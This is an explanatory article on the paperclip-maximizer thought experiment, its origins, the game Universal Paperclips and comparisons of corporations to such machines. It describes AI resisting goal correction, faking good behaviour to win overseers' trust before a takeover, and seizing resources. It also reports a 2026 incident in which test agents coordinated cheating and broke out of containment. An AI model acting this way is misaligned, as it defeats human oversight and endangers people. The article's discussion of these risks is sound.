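# The paperclip maximizer in popular culture and as a metaphor for corporations

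## What the paperclip maximizer is and how it became famous

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined, highly capable artificial intelligence whose only final goal, the only thing it wants for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the story, it turns the Earth, including people, into paperclips and paperclip factories, though it bears nobody ill will. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both used the example in 2003, and it has since become one of the best-known illustrations of the danger from advanced AI. In 2017, Frank Lantz based the plot of his browser game *Universal Paperclips* on it, and the science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross compared corporations to such machines.

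### The story step by step

The original account is very short. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) first writes that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task, could have a goal as arbitrary as making paperclips and "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". He later imagines well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in designing the goal system, which leads the machine to turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Other writers filled in the steps between the design mistake and this outcome.

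The goal is deliberately dull. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, paperclips suit the story because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because making them, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, carries little apparent danger or emotional weight. Elon Musk later told a similar story about picking strawberries. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the goal exactly. The machine's utility, the quantity it tries to maximize, is proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If the first clip lasts t₁ seconds, the second t₂ and so on, then U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …, and the machine prefers action A to action B whenever it expects a higher U from A. People, forests and its makers' wishes affect its choices only through their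 effect on paperclips.

The story combines this goal with great ability. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a press account posted on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes a machine that begins by collecting clips. It realizes that being smarter would get it more of them, so it improves its own algorithms, and in time it buys clips, steals them and perhaps turns the whole Earth into a factory. The LessWrong wiki calls the runaway form of this process an intelligence explosion, in which each gain in ability helps to produce the next. The disaster does not strictly require one, since the wiki adds that an AI of fairly modest general intelligence might use some narrow trick to take over the rest of a heavily automated society.

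A paperclip maximizer has a use for all the matter and energy it can reach, and for the science and technology that would let it reach more. It also has a reason to refuse correction, because if its owners gave it a kinder goal, fewer paperclips would exist, which is worse by the machine's current standard. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence that starts out friendly. He argues that it will not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness, because someone who truly cares about you also wants to go on caring.

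People die in the story because they are made of useful atoms and because they might interfere. Yudkowsky writes, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you." *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), published by the Singularity Institute, where he worked, makes the same point in a section titled "Indifference, Not Malice" and contrasts it with a "robot rebellion" by machines that develop primate-like resentments. In a blog post on a University of Texas site, Arun agrees that the outcome would be a catastrophe for humanity, but doubts that the world afterwards would be a silent heap of paperclips, since relentless production might lead to exploration, conflict and perhaps even culture as side effects.

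### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The paperclip maximizer story depends on two general claims, which Bostrom (2012) gave their standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a very clever machine could, in principle, have nearly any final goal, and so could a dim one. The name comes from Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at almost every point on the graph. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same instrumental goals, such as getting money or staying in operation, because these help them achieve their final goals.

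The story opens with a brilliant mind that has a trivial purpose, which rests on orthogonality. The machine can learn all about why people want paperclips, which is to hold sheets together, without coming to share that purpose. A common first objection is that such a clever mind would notice how pointless its own purpose was. Keith Henson raised something like this in February 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He suggested that a machine that thought about what paper clips are for might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, which do a better job, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?"

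Bostrom's own defence depends on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but he does not need Hume to be right. Even if objective moral facts exist, and any fully rational being who understood them would act on them, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever further faculty that understanding takes. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may well be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants. Critics who think that great planning skill cannot exist without moral insight will reject this argument, and moral realism remains one of the main lines of attack on the thesis.

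The thesis is also more modest than the story makes it look, since it claims only that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible. Bostrom also believes that such simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which someone could deny while accepting the thesis. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a Philosophical Disquisitions commentary on his later book, points out another assumption, that the machine's final goals have to be overwhelming and stable over time, and notes that Bostrom supposes only that a machine *could* have such goals.

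The story depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful to almost any agent, whatever its final goal. Bostrom lists five: continuing to exist, keeping its final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. These would help a paperclip maximizer just as much as they would help a machine whose goal was to compute the decimals of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He credits the groundwork to Stephen Omohundro, who in 2008 called such tendencies "basic drives" and expected any advanced AI to have them unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

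A small target does not obviously remove the problem. Suppose the machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Each further check raises its chance of success slightly, though by less each time. Since the machine has no other goal, it may have no better use for its time, so it keeps testing and gathering resources for more tests as long as this doesn't interfere with its goal.

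Bostrom qualifies these claims. The case for limitless expansion is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can spread through space using few resources. A latecomer might find that others already hold everything within reach. An agent that would normally resist changes to its goals might also rewrite them itself so that others could trust its promises.

The ending depends on both theses and on a machine powerful enough to defeat humanity. Before a machine has that power, its good behaviour is little evidence that it is safe. An AI whose goal was to calculate decimals of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most decimals, but once it expected to produce more by destroying humanity, Bostrom writes, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn".

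For two decades, these arguments were about hypothetical machines. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examined an incident during OpenAI's testing of AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve honestly. More than 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorized message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of containment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be useful to the group in general, without a specific account of how it would help them cheat. This is a recognizable form of instrumental convergence, and it supports the paperclip story's claim that AI agents will seek generally useful resources. It isn't evidence for the story's premise that an AI would have a single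 fixed final goal, because nothing in the incident required one.

### Who thought of it first

The earliest confirmed public mention is Yudkowsky's message of 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He wrote of hostile AIs with no admirable qualities beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom's paper is dated only by year, but he presented it at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August 2003 and put the text on his website within days.

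Yudkowsky's message appeared more than four months before Bostrom's paper, but this does not settle who had the idea first. Authors write conference papers well before the conference, so Bostrom may already have had the example in a draft by March. Yudkowsky's message mentions paperclips in passing, without explanation, so he may have used the example before or just made it up. The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom cites two of Yudkowsky's writings but credits nobody for the paperclips.

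Yudkowsky said on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. Five years later he offered $200 for an older message that he remembered sending, but no one seems to have found it. A comment under *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a LessWrong post on the early history of the field, describes a public mirror of Extropians posts from 1996 to 2003 that can be searched. One search with an AI model found nothing earlier on Extropians or SL4, but it dated the first paperclip discussion on SL4 to June 2004, four months after the exchange with Henson, so it clearly missed things.

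LessWrong has changed its account of where the idea came from. An older version of its page, the LessWrong wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, lists Bostrom's paper first in its references. The edit history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research, shows the credit changing from Bostrom to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky "circa 2003", and then to Yudkowsky's mailing list message. The dates would fit equally well if the two men had come up with the idea separately, or if they had discussed it in a conversation that left no record.

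### Two meanings of the same image

The two men have also used paperclips to describe different failures. In Bostrom's version, programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and he then warns us to be careful what we wish for, because we might get it. Most readers have understood this as a story about a machine that does exactly what it was told. Researchers call that failure outer misalignment, meaning that the goal people gave the AI was not what they really wanted.

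In a dispute in May 2003, for example, Yudkowsky objected to a proposal to have an AI learn to value happiness as it appears in human faces, voices and body language. He argued that quintillions of tiny mechanical mannequins would also satisfy this goal, and that the AI would appear to work properly until it had the power to replace people with them. Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers this objection in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

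In Yudkowsky's later account, which he set out on Twitter in December 2018, nobody asks for paperclips. The builders try to give the AI some other goal and lose control of what it comes to value. Its values look random to humans, and a tiny molecular structure shaped like a paperclip happens to satisfy them best per gram. LessWrong now calls this version the squiggle maximizer. The failure is inner misalignment, in which training leaves the AI with a goal other than the one people tried to give it. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten repeats Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to leave as many surviving children as they can, but most people who know this do not arrange their lives around it. An AI might likewise know what its makers intended without caring about it.

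The early texts support this later account only weakly. The March 2003 message does not explain how the machine got its goal. In the 2004 exchange, Yudkowsky told Henson that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process". This sounds more like a warning against choosing the wrong goal, although he was arguing about whether distant copies of an AI would stay in agreement. LessWrong's editors seem to have noticed the problem. Their page once stated flatly that inner misalignment was the original lesson, but a later edit changed this to something that Yudkowsky "has since stated". Despite his text's reputation, Bostrom never writes that anyone ordered paperclips, and a mistake in designing a goal system could be either a wrongly chosen goal or inner misalignment.

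### From mailing lists to the newspapers

For about ten years, the paperclip maximizer was known mostly to people who already worried about AI. On LessWrong, someone posted in character as a paperclip maximizer under the name Clippy, which is also the nickname of the paperclip-shaped assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office. While explaining electronic money to Clippy, one member stopped to ask how anyone could know that Clippy would not turn them all into paperclips. The LessWrong wiki lists dozens of posts on the theme, including a 2017 post about a Halloween costume and a 2022 short story by Gwern, "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", whose title plays on the Office assistant's catchphrase.

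Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers, and journalists picked up the paperclip example. Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips*, apparently a repost of a 2016 article from The Economist, begins, "As doomsday scenarios go, it does not sound terribly frightening". In that version the AI itself "decides" to amass paperclips, whereas in the account on the Cambridge site people program the goal and "bad programming" is to blame. Neither account distinguishes between outer and inner misalignment. *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry in Know Your Meme's online catalogue of internet jokes, traces the idea to Bostrom's 2003 paper and describes an AI designed solely to make paperclips, which is probably the version most people have encountered.

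AI companies know the image well enough to joke about it. In November 2023, during the week of OpenAI's leadership crisis, a story circulated that its rival Anthropic had once sent thousands of paper clips in the shape of OpenAI's logo to OpenAI's offices. *Rival Prank* (Harikrishnan, 2023) took the story from *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023), which the Wall Street Journal had published two days earlier.

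A 2025 Business Standard review of two books about OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, applied the image to the people building AI rather than to an AI. According to the review, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* argues that the pursuit of superintelligence has become a figurative paper clip factory, devouring energy, minerals and human labour. The reviewer adds that Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* leaves readers suspecting that the seemingly innocuous paper clip maker who ends up running the world could be Altman.

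## Universal Paperclips, the game that puts the player in the machine's place

*Universal Paperclips* is a free browser game in which the player plays as the AI. Frank Lantz, who directed New York University's Game Center, released it on 9 October 2017. It has almost no graphics, only text, numbers and buttons. At the start, the player makes paperclips one at a time by pressing a button labelled "Make Paperclip". By the end, the player has turned all the matter in the universe into 30 septendecillion (3 × 10⁵⁵) paperclips.

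Players call this kind of game a clicker, an incremental game or an idle game. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) uses the designer Alexander King's definition, a game with at least one number or currency that rises at a set rate with little or no effort and that the player can spend to make it rise faster. Tyler Glaiel's *Number* (2013) has little else. Mullally's *Wasting Time* describes a number in the middle of the screen that rises by 0.1 a second. When it reaches 1, the player can spend it to speed up the count, and can later do so again at a higher price. Prices rise slightly faster than the number does, so the waits get longer, and the game never ends.

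The genre grew out of parody. Ian Bogost's *Cow Clicker* (2010), a satire of Facebook farming games, gave each player a cow to click once every six hours, and to his surprise it became a hit. According to *2017*, a history of Lantz's game from 50 Years of Text Games, Lantz saw how to make *Cow Clicker* more fun, and Bogost told him he had missed the point.

### From a small business to the end of the universe

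In the first stage, the player runs a business. Every clip uses an inch of wire, which must be bought, so the player sells clips, adjusts the price to public demand and buys machines that make clips without any clicking. After 2,000 clips, the AI can start adding processors and memory. Processors generate "operations", which are used for research projects, and memory limits how many operations the AI can store. The AI's human supervisors control how many processors and how much memory it gets, and the screen shows their confidence in it as a number called Trust.

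The machine earns some Trust by reaching production targets and much of the rest by doing good. The Universal Paperclips Wiki lists the rewards: 10 points for curing cancer, 12 for world peace, 15 for solving global warming and 20 for curing male pattern baldness. All four require an earlier project called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, named after Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In the game, this project earns the machine one point of Trust. The game's AI understands what people value and uses that knowledge to get more processors, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

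When the AI has no more good works to perform, the player sends its supervisors money. The first gift costs $500,000 and the price doubles each time, so ten gifts total $511.5 million. The AI can afford them by then because it trades on the stock market and has taken over its competitors.

At 100 Trust, the player can release the HypnoDrones, which the project list describes as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". The game then displays a message that all of Earth's resources are now available for clip production, but it doesn't show what happens to the people. Schmalzer explains that the display contains only what is useful to the machine, which no longer includes humanity.

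Money and Trust disappear in the second stage, so a player who spent the whole first stage worrying about cash immediately stops. Some drones gather matter, others turn it into wire, and factories made of paperclips make more paperclips, while the player tries to build enough solar farms to power everything. An essay in Vice compares this change in sub-goals to the basic drives that Omohundro described. Because money mattered only while it bought wire, the change is probably the game's clearest lesson in instrumental goals.

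Once the Earth is gone, the player launches self-replicating probes and divides a limited number of points among their abilities, such as speed, replication and resistance to hazards. These points are also called Trust, which the AI now gives to its probes as its supervisors once gave it to the AI. More Trust makes the probes more capable, but some undergo "value drift" and become Drifters, which no longer care about paperclips. When there are a million Drifters, they start a war. A screen reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games shows 77.6 octillion descendants of the original probes, of which 5.9 octillion, or about 8 per cent, have drifted.

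The player's AI is a machine that was told to make paperclips and does so. The Drifters more closely resemble inner misalignment, since their maker wanted paperclips and they came to value something else. The comparison is loose, because the game sets a rate of drift but doesn't explain the cause. Still, the game complicates Bostrom's claim that an agent will protect its final goal. The player's AI keeps its own goal but cannot guarantee that its copies will share it, and it accepts some losses to grow faster.

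Once all other matter has been used up, the Emperor of Drift, leader of the defeated Drifters, offers the AI exile in a new world. If the player accepts, the game restarts in a neighbouring or simulated universe with a 10 per cent bonus. If the player refuses, value drift ends for good and only the machine itself is left to use. The player dismantles the probes, drones, factories, processors and finally the memory, then makes the last hundred or so clips by hand with the original button.

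Vice's essay interprets accepting the Drifters' offer as an admission that the goal was arbitrary. A strict paperclip maximizer might instead accept because a new universe contains far more potential paperclips than its own body does. But it would have to believe the Drifters and decide whether simulated paperclips count. Refusing also fits the thought experiment, because the machine's survival was only a means of making paperclips. Yudkowsky's version of the goal also includes how long each paperclip lasts, so his machine might keep part of itself running to look after them.

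### The growth in numbers

TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, notes that a paperclip weighs about a gram and that the game's final total of 3 × 10⁵⁵ clips matches an estimate of the mass of the observable universe in grams. If the machine started with one clip and kept doubling its total, it would reach that number after about 184 doublings. It would use up the Earth's mass, about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, after about 92 doublings, halfway through the process.

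Ten doublings before consuming the whole Earth, the machine would have consumed only about a thousandth of it. The other 92 doublings would be enough to consume the rest of the universe, because on these figures the universe outweighs the Earth by about the same factor as the Earth outweighs a paperclip.

This is only an illustration. The game's actual growth curve has plateaus, sudden jumps and long waits. Hilary Lantz, a software designer and Frank Lantz's wife, worked out its equations. The game runs in JavaScript, whose ordinary number format can store every whole number exactly only up to about nine quadrillion, or 2⁵³, so the count on the screen is rounded in the later stages. In GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, Frank Lantz said that people have no natural intuition for exponential growth and that a good clicker lets them "feel the weight"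 of it.

### How it was made and received

Lantz began the game to teach himself JavaScript. He expected to spend a weekend on it, but it took nine months. Game designer Bennett Foddy added the space battles. Wired reported in October 2017 that 450,000 people had played it in the first 11 days and that most of them had finished it. 50 Years of Text Games puts the later total at two million. Players can't buy anything in the browser version, unlike in many of the social games that inspired the genre. Lantz later released a paid version for phones with the tagline "You won't be able to stop."

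Some reviewers of *Universal Paperclips* found they couldn't stop playing. A Vice reviewer played until two in the morning and woke at about four wanting to keep clicking.

### Is this what it is like to be the machine?

Lantz thinks this absorption teaches something. He told GamesBeat that playing gives "direct, first-hand experience of what it's like to be a disembodied intelligence" in ruthless pursuit of an arbitrary goal. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Frank Lantz* (2018), he stressed that the player is intelligent yet becomes entranced by making a number go up. The player's own behavior could therefore answer the objection that no intelligent mind would devote itself to something so pointless.

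The game is only a partial answer. It shows that a person can pursue an arbitrary goal intelligently for several hours, but the player's final goal isn't paperclips. People play because it is fun, or because they want to see what the next button does, and the clips are a means to that. Lantz himself says the only reason to want the number to go up is that it's fun to make it go up. The reviewer who was awake at four also wanted to sleep, and this conflict, which a paperclip maximizer wouldn't feel, is a large part of why the game feels like a compulsion.

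Schmalzer goes further than Lantz. He draws on the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's work on the "machine zone", slot-machine gamblers' name for a trance in which their worries and even their awareness of their bodies fade. Clickers produce something similar, he argues, as the numbers rise faster and the player has to do less. The player and the fictional AI follow the same rule, to make paperclips, so in his view both become the paperclip maximizer. But he adds that the player gets only a sense of how the machine thinks and never shares its point of view, because everything reaches the player through a screen, buttons and readable figures, none of which a computer needs in order to interact with itself.

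A more important difference from the thought experiment is that the player chooses from a list of projects Lantz wrote in advance. Bostrom's machine is frightening partly because it could find methods that nobody had thought of. The game conveys such a machine's motivation much better than its ingenuity.

Lantz also wants players to "lean back" from the game and wonder what else in their lives works like this. When the Y Combinator interviewer asked whether the average player learns such lessons, he answered, "Maybe I'm painting a picture of something that's not really happening." *Cow Clicker* gives some reason to doubt that players do. It drew more than 50,000 players in its first few months, and according to Schmalzer many of them just enjoyed it and missed the satire. Thoughtful reviews of *Universal Paperclips* don't show whether ordinary players reflect on the game, because reviewers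 do so as part of their job. A proper test would compare what ordinary players believe about AI before and after they play.

### Where the game departs from the thought experiment

Yudkowsky admired the way the machine wins. He told Wired that the AI is strategic, "building hypnodrones, but not releasing them before it's ready", and too smart to get into a long fight with the humans. Its cancer cure works, but that is no evidence of goodwill, as Bostrom warned about early good behaviour. Lantz said in PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before* that he had planned from the beginning for the AI to do amazing things to prove its loyalty, then "instantly throw all of it under the bus".

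But the game enforces patience by requiring 100 Trust to release the drones, so nobody can release them too early and fail. They always work, and humanity never resists. The player can't go bankrupt in the first stage either, because an AI with no wire and no money can beg its supervisors for another spool in exchange for one Trust. A careless player can get stuck for hours, or lose nearly all the probes in space, but the humans cannot win. The game assumes that a real AI could take over like this, which is one of the main points of dispute about the thought experiment.

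The player also chose to start and can close the browser tab, whereas the people in the story never consented and the machine has no reason to stop. Lantz told Y Combinator that he wants the game's hooks to be "consensual".

Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a hostile essay from 2017, considers a single all-powerful AI a remote possibility. It doubts that a machine capable of such elaborate plans would remain unable to interpret its creators' intentions, and suggests that the machine would see humanity as a resource to harness. The game answers the first point with an AI that reads people well enough to win their complete trust and still pursues only paperclips. That AI does harness humanity, but only while it needs customers and supervisors.

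Rhizome's economic criticism is harder to dismiss. The essay calls the thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and complains that Bostrom criticizes the race to build AI but not the economic system that produced it. The first stage of the game fits this reading. GamesBeat's *This paper clip sim will cause your next existential crisis* compares it to a business simulation from a college finance class, and for a long time the player mostly does what an ambitious company would do: advertise, cut costs, buy a rival and aim for a monopoly. Unlike a company, though, the AI makes money in order to make paperclips, and Rhizome notes that players have to retrain themselves to put the clips first.

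Lantz has neither adopted nor rejected the economic reading. When PCGamesInsider.biz suggested that the ending was the ultimate conclusion of consumerism, he replied, "I think all of those themes are in there", but added that he was not trying to convey a specific message. He said he was interested in the relationship between what people can do and what they should do. He told GamesBeat that while plotting the game he had asked himself what a great storyteller would do, and he gave Ted Chiang as one example. Later that year, Chiang published his own comparison of companies with paperclip maximizers.

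## Are corporations paperclip maximizers? The arguments of Ted Chiang and Charles Stross

Chiang and Stross both made the comparison in December 2017. Chiang's essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), appeared on BuzzFeed on 18 December. Later that month, Stross gave a talk at a hacker conference in Leipzig, *Dude, you broke the future!* (2017), in which he called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He said afterwards that he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing the talk and had been writing on the subject since 2010. Others had already drawn the comparison. In his lecture slides, the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers described corporate entities as AIs that we have created. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post that uses the abbreviation for "unfriendly AI", describes corporations as AIs that use people as components.

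Chiang's essay uses the example of a strawberry-picking AI, which Elon Musk described in an April 2017 Vanity Fair article, and never mentions paperclips. The AI redesigns itself to pick more strawberries and might decide that the best way to do so is to destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Except for the strawberries, this is the popular version of the paperclip story, in which people give an AI a harmless-sounding task.

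### Chiang's argument

Chiang thinks the strawberry-picking AI lacks insight. Psychologists use the word for a patient's awareness of being ill, and he extends it to the ability to recognize patterns in one's own behaviour. He used to find it odd that these imagined machines could solve problems no human could, yet could not step back and ask whether their current plan was a good idea, as almost every adult has done. He writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realize that a planet of strawberry fields "isn't actually in its or anyone else's best interests".

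The word "its" is the problem, because if strawberries are the machine's only final goal, a planet covered in them would satisfy that goal. Under the orthogonality thesis, the machine could review its plan repeatedly and understand why people object without giving their objections any weight.

Chiang stopped finding the imagined machines odd when he realized that we already live among machines without insight and "just call them corporations". He grants that people run corporations and are presumably capable of insight. But he argues that capitalism does not reward them for using it and pushes them to replace their own judgement of what is good with the market's. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang also sees a lack of outside control in both cases. The internet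 was almost entirely unregulated, and people who worry about AI tend to assume that nobody will be able to use the off switch.

This is a reasonable account of how a company can ignore the harm it does, but it weakens Chiang's complaint about the AI. As he describes them, the managers can see the harm but have no reason to act on it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes this point about Facebook in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). The company "knows" that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships, in the sense that its employees do, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander expects a superintelligence to be in much the same position.

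Chiang then asks why anyone would imagine a superintelligence like this. He argues that the idea of superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could equally well picture a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans to understand. In his view, technologists picture something that grows exponentially, destroys its competitors and ends up with a monopoly because every startup wants to do those things.

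The mathematician is a poor example of a harmless alternative, because instrumental convergence would lead it to seek resources, just as Bostrom's calculator of pi would. One reader made this objection under Alexander's post, and another pointed out that even if most possible superintelligences were harmless, a single dangerous one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Convergence is also another possible explanation for the resemblance Chiang noticed. Growth and resources help almost anything that pursues a goal in competition with others, so companies and AIs could come to behave alike without anybody modelling one on the other.

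Chiang concludes from the resemblance that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He rejects the more cynical theory that technology companies spread the fear to distract people from what the companies themselves are doing, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would gain from such a distraction, was complacent about AI. (Researchers have since tested by experiment whether talk of extinction does distract people from present harms.) He writes that the doomsayers' fears are probably sincere, but that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He thinks people should worry instead about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. These companies escape the usual tests for a monopoly because they do not raise prices for consumers, even though it is almost impossible to run a business online without Google's services.

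### Alexander's reply and the case for Chiang

Alexander agrees with much of the comparison. In his view, evolution optimizes for reproduction, politics for electability and capitalism for money, and companies and superintelligences belong to the same class of non-human optimizers. But he objects to using the likeness as evidence that the danger from AI is imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars because the same process drives both, but this resemblance doesn't show that fusion plants are impossible. If companies show that a system can pursue a narrow goal while disregarding what people value, a machine that does the same is somewhat more plausible.

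Alexander also disputes the history. The theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), Chiang has since traced the popularity of the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge greatly influenced the Extropians in the 1990s, and they influenced AI research in the following decade. This account fits the record better, since Yudkowsky sent his 2003 message about paperclips to the Extropians' mailing list, but it also makes the idea harder to blame on the habits of startup founders.

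Even a correct account of the motive would not refute the claim. Alexander notes that many Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming and that Hollywood has a record of sexual harassment, but the harassment has no bearing on how carbon dioxide affects the climate. Motives matter to someone who believes in AI risk only because Musk and Bill Gates do, since that person is relying on their judgement, but they matter much less to someone who has followed the argument. Some of Alexander's readers complained that he had not set out that argument either. He replied that he would answer a direct argument when Chiang made one, and linked to his FAQ on superintelligence.

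Several other readers defended Chiang by saying that he was writing about capitalism. They read him as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons billionaires think AI is dangerous, which implies nothing about whether AI is safe. BuzzFeed's introduction supports this reading, since it presents the essay as part of a series about the forces that had shaped people's lives that year. The sentence about a "real threat" can also be read this way, because a sincere fear proves nothing. But Chiang goes on to write that we don't need to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI research division, and that is a claim about AI. The defence works for his criticism of the companies, which has its own evidence and would be just as strong without the claim about DeepMind.

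The evidence Chiang gave for this view dates from 2017. AlphaGo Zero had recently become the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself. Chiang was not alarmed, partly because its techniques were no use for physical tasks and a robot that could walk into your kitchen and scramble some eggs was still a long way off. Since then, general-purpose models have learned to write software, prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and work for long periods as agents on computer networks. None of this requires a robot that can do physical tasks, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of containment in 2026 did so through software alone.

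Chiang has also disputed the danger from AI more directly. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, summarizes Chiang's 2021 case that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. In January 2025 Chiang told Crockett, in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that language models no more reason than a telephone switchboard does. That claim is very hard to maintain now that such models have produced correct proofs of open problems.

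Chiang's best later argument does not depend on what AI can or cannot do. He asks Crockett whether anyone would want ExxonMobil to have an AI that did exactly what its owner told it to. Yet no company would buy an AI that did what was best for the whole world, whatever its owner said. Solving the technical problem of getting an AI to follow instructions therefore does not settle whose instructions it follows. This danger adds to the one in the paperclip story rather than replacing it, because ExxonMobil might also end up with an AI that obeyed nobody.

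The historian Jill Lepore offers a slightly different version of Chiang's view in an interview with Scientific American. She says there is no particular reason to expect robots to behave like this, except that the people programming them run corporations that do. If ruthless companies are likely to build ruthless machines, then Chiang's criticism of business becomes a reason to worry about AI.

### Stross and "slow AI"

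Stross begins by quoting Stewart Kyd, who in the 1790s defined a corporation as many individuals united into one body that can own property, make contracts and sue, and that outlives its members. In 1844, Britain let people register such bodies for a fee. They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they have goals. Stross compares employees to the cells of a body because the company can replace any of them, even the chief executive, and he cites the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose company had just dismissed him. He calls a corporation a slow AI because it is an artificial agent that pursues its goals through human parts.

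Every company needs revenue, whatever its purpose. Stross describes Musk's firms as maximizers of batteries, solar panels and cargo in orbit, but without money each of them would go bust or a bigger company would take it over. He calls revenue an instrumental goal, "as vital to them as breathing is for us mammals". He also calls it the "common implicit paperclip-maximizer goal" of all companies, which is a different claim. A brewery that wants money only to make beer has no use for money that doesn't help it do that. If its final goal were money, it would give up beer as soon as something else paid better, and only then would it resemble a paperclip maximizer. The AI in *Universal Paperclips* treats money as the first kind of brewery does, and drops it once it no longer buys wire.

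Stross partly concedes this near the end of his argument, where he says that real companies, unlike "the naive vision of a paperclip maximizer", have several agendas: their stated purpose, profit, expansion into new areas and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

His main example is the car. Mass motoring requires petrol stations, pipelines and access to oil, and he attributes the occupation of Iraq to the need for that access. Mass motoring also led to laws against jaywalking and encouraged sprawling suburbs, which buses and trams serve badly. He says the car industry alone isn't a pure paperclip maximizer, but together with oil, road building and accident insurance it forms a "paperclip maximizing ecosystem" that kills about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of selling cars.

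The deaths resemble those in the paperclip story in that nobody in the industry wants them. But an ecosystem has no single goal. Insurers pay out when cars crash, so their interests partly conflict with those of a manufacturer that would rather not spend money on safety. People also want cars, whereas nobody in the thought experiment wants trillions of paperclips. And Stross uses the car to show that regulation can work. Brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and crumple zones were not standard in the 1970s. The law now requires much higher standards.

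Stross gives two reasons why regulation often fails. The first is capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Governments need people who understand a complicated technology, and most of those people work in the industry. Ajit Pai, who had just voted to end net neutrality rules as head of the American communications regulator, was a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon. The second reason is delay. The European rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people, and the European Court of Justice did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until December 2017, eight years after the company was founded.

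Stross shares some of Chiang's scorn. He calls Musk "mirror-blind", compares belief in the singularity to a religion and sees little evidence that self-directed, human-like AI is coming soon. Cory Doctorow, another science fiction writer, reported on the talk in Boing Boing (2017) and grouped himself with Chiang and Stross as people who think technology bosses project fears of their own businesses onto computers. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summarized the talk as "don't worry about AI".

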